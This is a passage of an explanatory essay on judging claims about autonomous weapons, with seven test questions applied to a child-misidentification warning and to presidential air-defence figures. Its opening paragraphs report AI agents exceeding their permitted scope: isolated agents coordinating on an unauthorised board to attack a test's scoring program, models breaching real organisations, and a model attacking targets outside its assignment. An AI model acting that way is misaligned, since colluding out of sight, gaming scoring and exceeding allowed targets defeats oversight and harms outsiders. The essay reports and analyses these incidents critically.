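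METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

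Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in more controlled tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An older model did so in 6.3%.

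These incidents make the general mechanism in the 2023 story much harder to dismiss. Software working towards a goal or score used methods its owners had not allowed, and in two cases it harmed outsiders. The barriers meant to contain it also failed, which should worry any army that relies on a software setting to keep a weapon within limits.

But most autonomous weapons lack the abilities of these agents. A drone with terminal guidance can't read a message, write a program or work out that a radio tower carries the operator's orders. The OpenAI agents had also already been told to hack, so they went beyond their permitted targets rather than taking up violence on their own. None of the three published accounts describes an agent attacking a supervisor to escape a veto.

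The numbers don't apply directly to weapons. The 29.2% figure comes from one model in one simulated test without its usual safeguards. The 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack were in contact with each other, so their behavior is closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.

The incidents would be directly relevant to weapons if an army let similar agents assign targets or launch drones. A test of such agents should use the military software itself, with realistic orders and a clear limit on what the agent may do, and count how often the agent exceeds that limit.

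### Seven questions

These cases suggest some practical questions for anyone who reads a new claim, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

- **Is the system real?** A brochure, a prototype and a weapon in service are different kinds of evidence. With a simulation, somebody should be able to say who ran it and when.
- **Is the mechanism spelled out?** Hamilton's story gave enough steps for a reader to find the arrangement it depends on. "The AI went rogue" does not.
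- **Did anyone show that autonomy was the cause?** A drone, a missile or a computer at the scene is not enough. The evidence has to show what the software decided.
- **What is the denominator?** Three of the four F-15Es destroyed in the Iran war by early October fell to friendly fire, but 75% is not an error rate. American aircraft had carried out 2,000 strikes by 3 March, and even that is the wrong number to divide by, because the risk depends on how often Kuwaiti pilots met American jets.
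- **How would people have done?** In 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, even though they had looked at the helicopters first. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* traced the Navy's 2024 shootdown of its own jet partly to rushed training, which a person-only system would not have cured.
- **Who gains from the claim?** The Future of Life Institute promoted a sequel to *Slaughterbots* in 2021 alongside an Amnesty International petition for a treaty. Manufacturers and defence ministries have interests too. An interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, not proof that the claim is false.
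- **What would prove it wrong?** "Terrorists will use swarms" can never fail without a date. "Terrorists will kill 1,000 people with autonomous drones by 2030" can.

### A warning about children

Kallenborn's warning to The Verge is worth testing in this way. He argued that a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals won't attack a child in the street, because children don't carry powerful radars, but that an AI targeting system might mistake the child for a soldier. He cited a study in which changing a single pixel made image recognition software reach a completely different conclusion.

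The system appears to be real, since the Kargu-2's manufacturer advertises that it can recognize people as targets. The mechanism is weaker than it sounds. He was probably referring to work by Su, Vargas and Sakurai, who used a computer to search for a pixel they could change to fool image-recognition software. They found one for about two thirds of very small images, 32 pixels square, but for only about 16% of larger ones. These deliberate attacks on digital pictures are little guide to how often software would confuse a child with a soldier by accident.

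Kallenborn himself called the frequency of such errors an open question. Even a 1% error rate would flag ten children in a town with 1,000 children, but almost none on an empty stretch of front line. Drone pilots also mistake civilians for soldiers, especially over a blurry video link. As a drone researcher, Kallenborn may gain some attention from a vivid example, but he was not selling a product.

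Researchers could test his warning by filming children and soldiers in varied clothing from realistic heights, then giving the same video to the software and to trained pilots. If the software rarely flagged a child and the pilots did so more often, his warning would be much weaker. Until someone runs that test, the warning is a credible description of a possible failure, but the single pixel is poor evidence for it.

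### A reassurance about air defence

On 16 November 2026 President Trump wrote that Iran had launched between 8,000 and 9,000 attack drones and about 2,000 ballistic missiles since the war began. He said that only two drones and one missile had got through and killed Americans. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Claims of Effective Defences Contrasted With Whistleblower's Account* reports his conclusion that 99.99% of the weapons had been shot down or had not killed any Americans.

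The percentage doesn't match his own figures. Three weapons out of 10,000 to 11,000 leave about 99.97%, and 99.99% would allow only one. The bigger problem, as IBTimes UK points out, is that the figure is not an interception rate. If the defences had shot down only 80% of 10,000 weapons, and only three of the remaining 2,000 had killed an American, the result would still be 99.97%.

Trump's measure therefore counts some damaging attacks as successes. The Congressional Research Service lists press reports of five tanker aircraft and a radar plane damaged at a Saudi air base in March. The measure also doesn't distinguish a drone that kills Kuwaitis from one that falls in the desert. And it doesn't show how much the automated defences helped, because pilots, jamming and poor Iranian aim may all have saved lives.

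The drone that killed the six soldiers in Kuwait is a useful test of the claim. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Army's own review. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. Soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier and had taken off their helmets. The review nevertheless concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, and that American bases in Kuwait had layered defences. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded there, said his command post had no system designed to protect it from air attack.

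One missed drone does not show that the defences generally failed, and they may well have performed impressively against thousands of others. But the president and the Army both benefit if people think the defences worked well, and the public can't check whether they did from a count of American deaths. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons each base's defences detected, fired at and hit, and how many got through. A high interception rate at bases that had working defences would support Trump's claim, and a long list of undetected drones would refute it.
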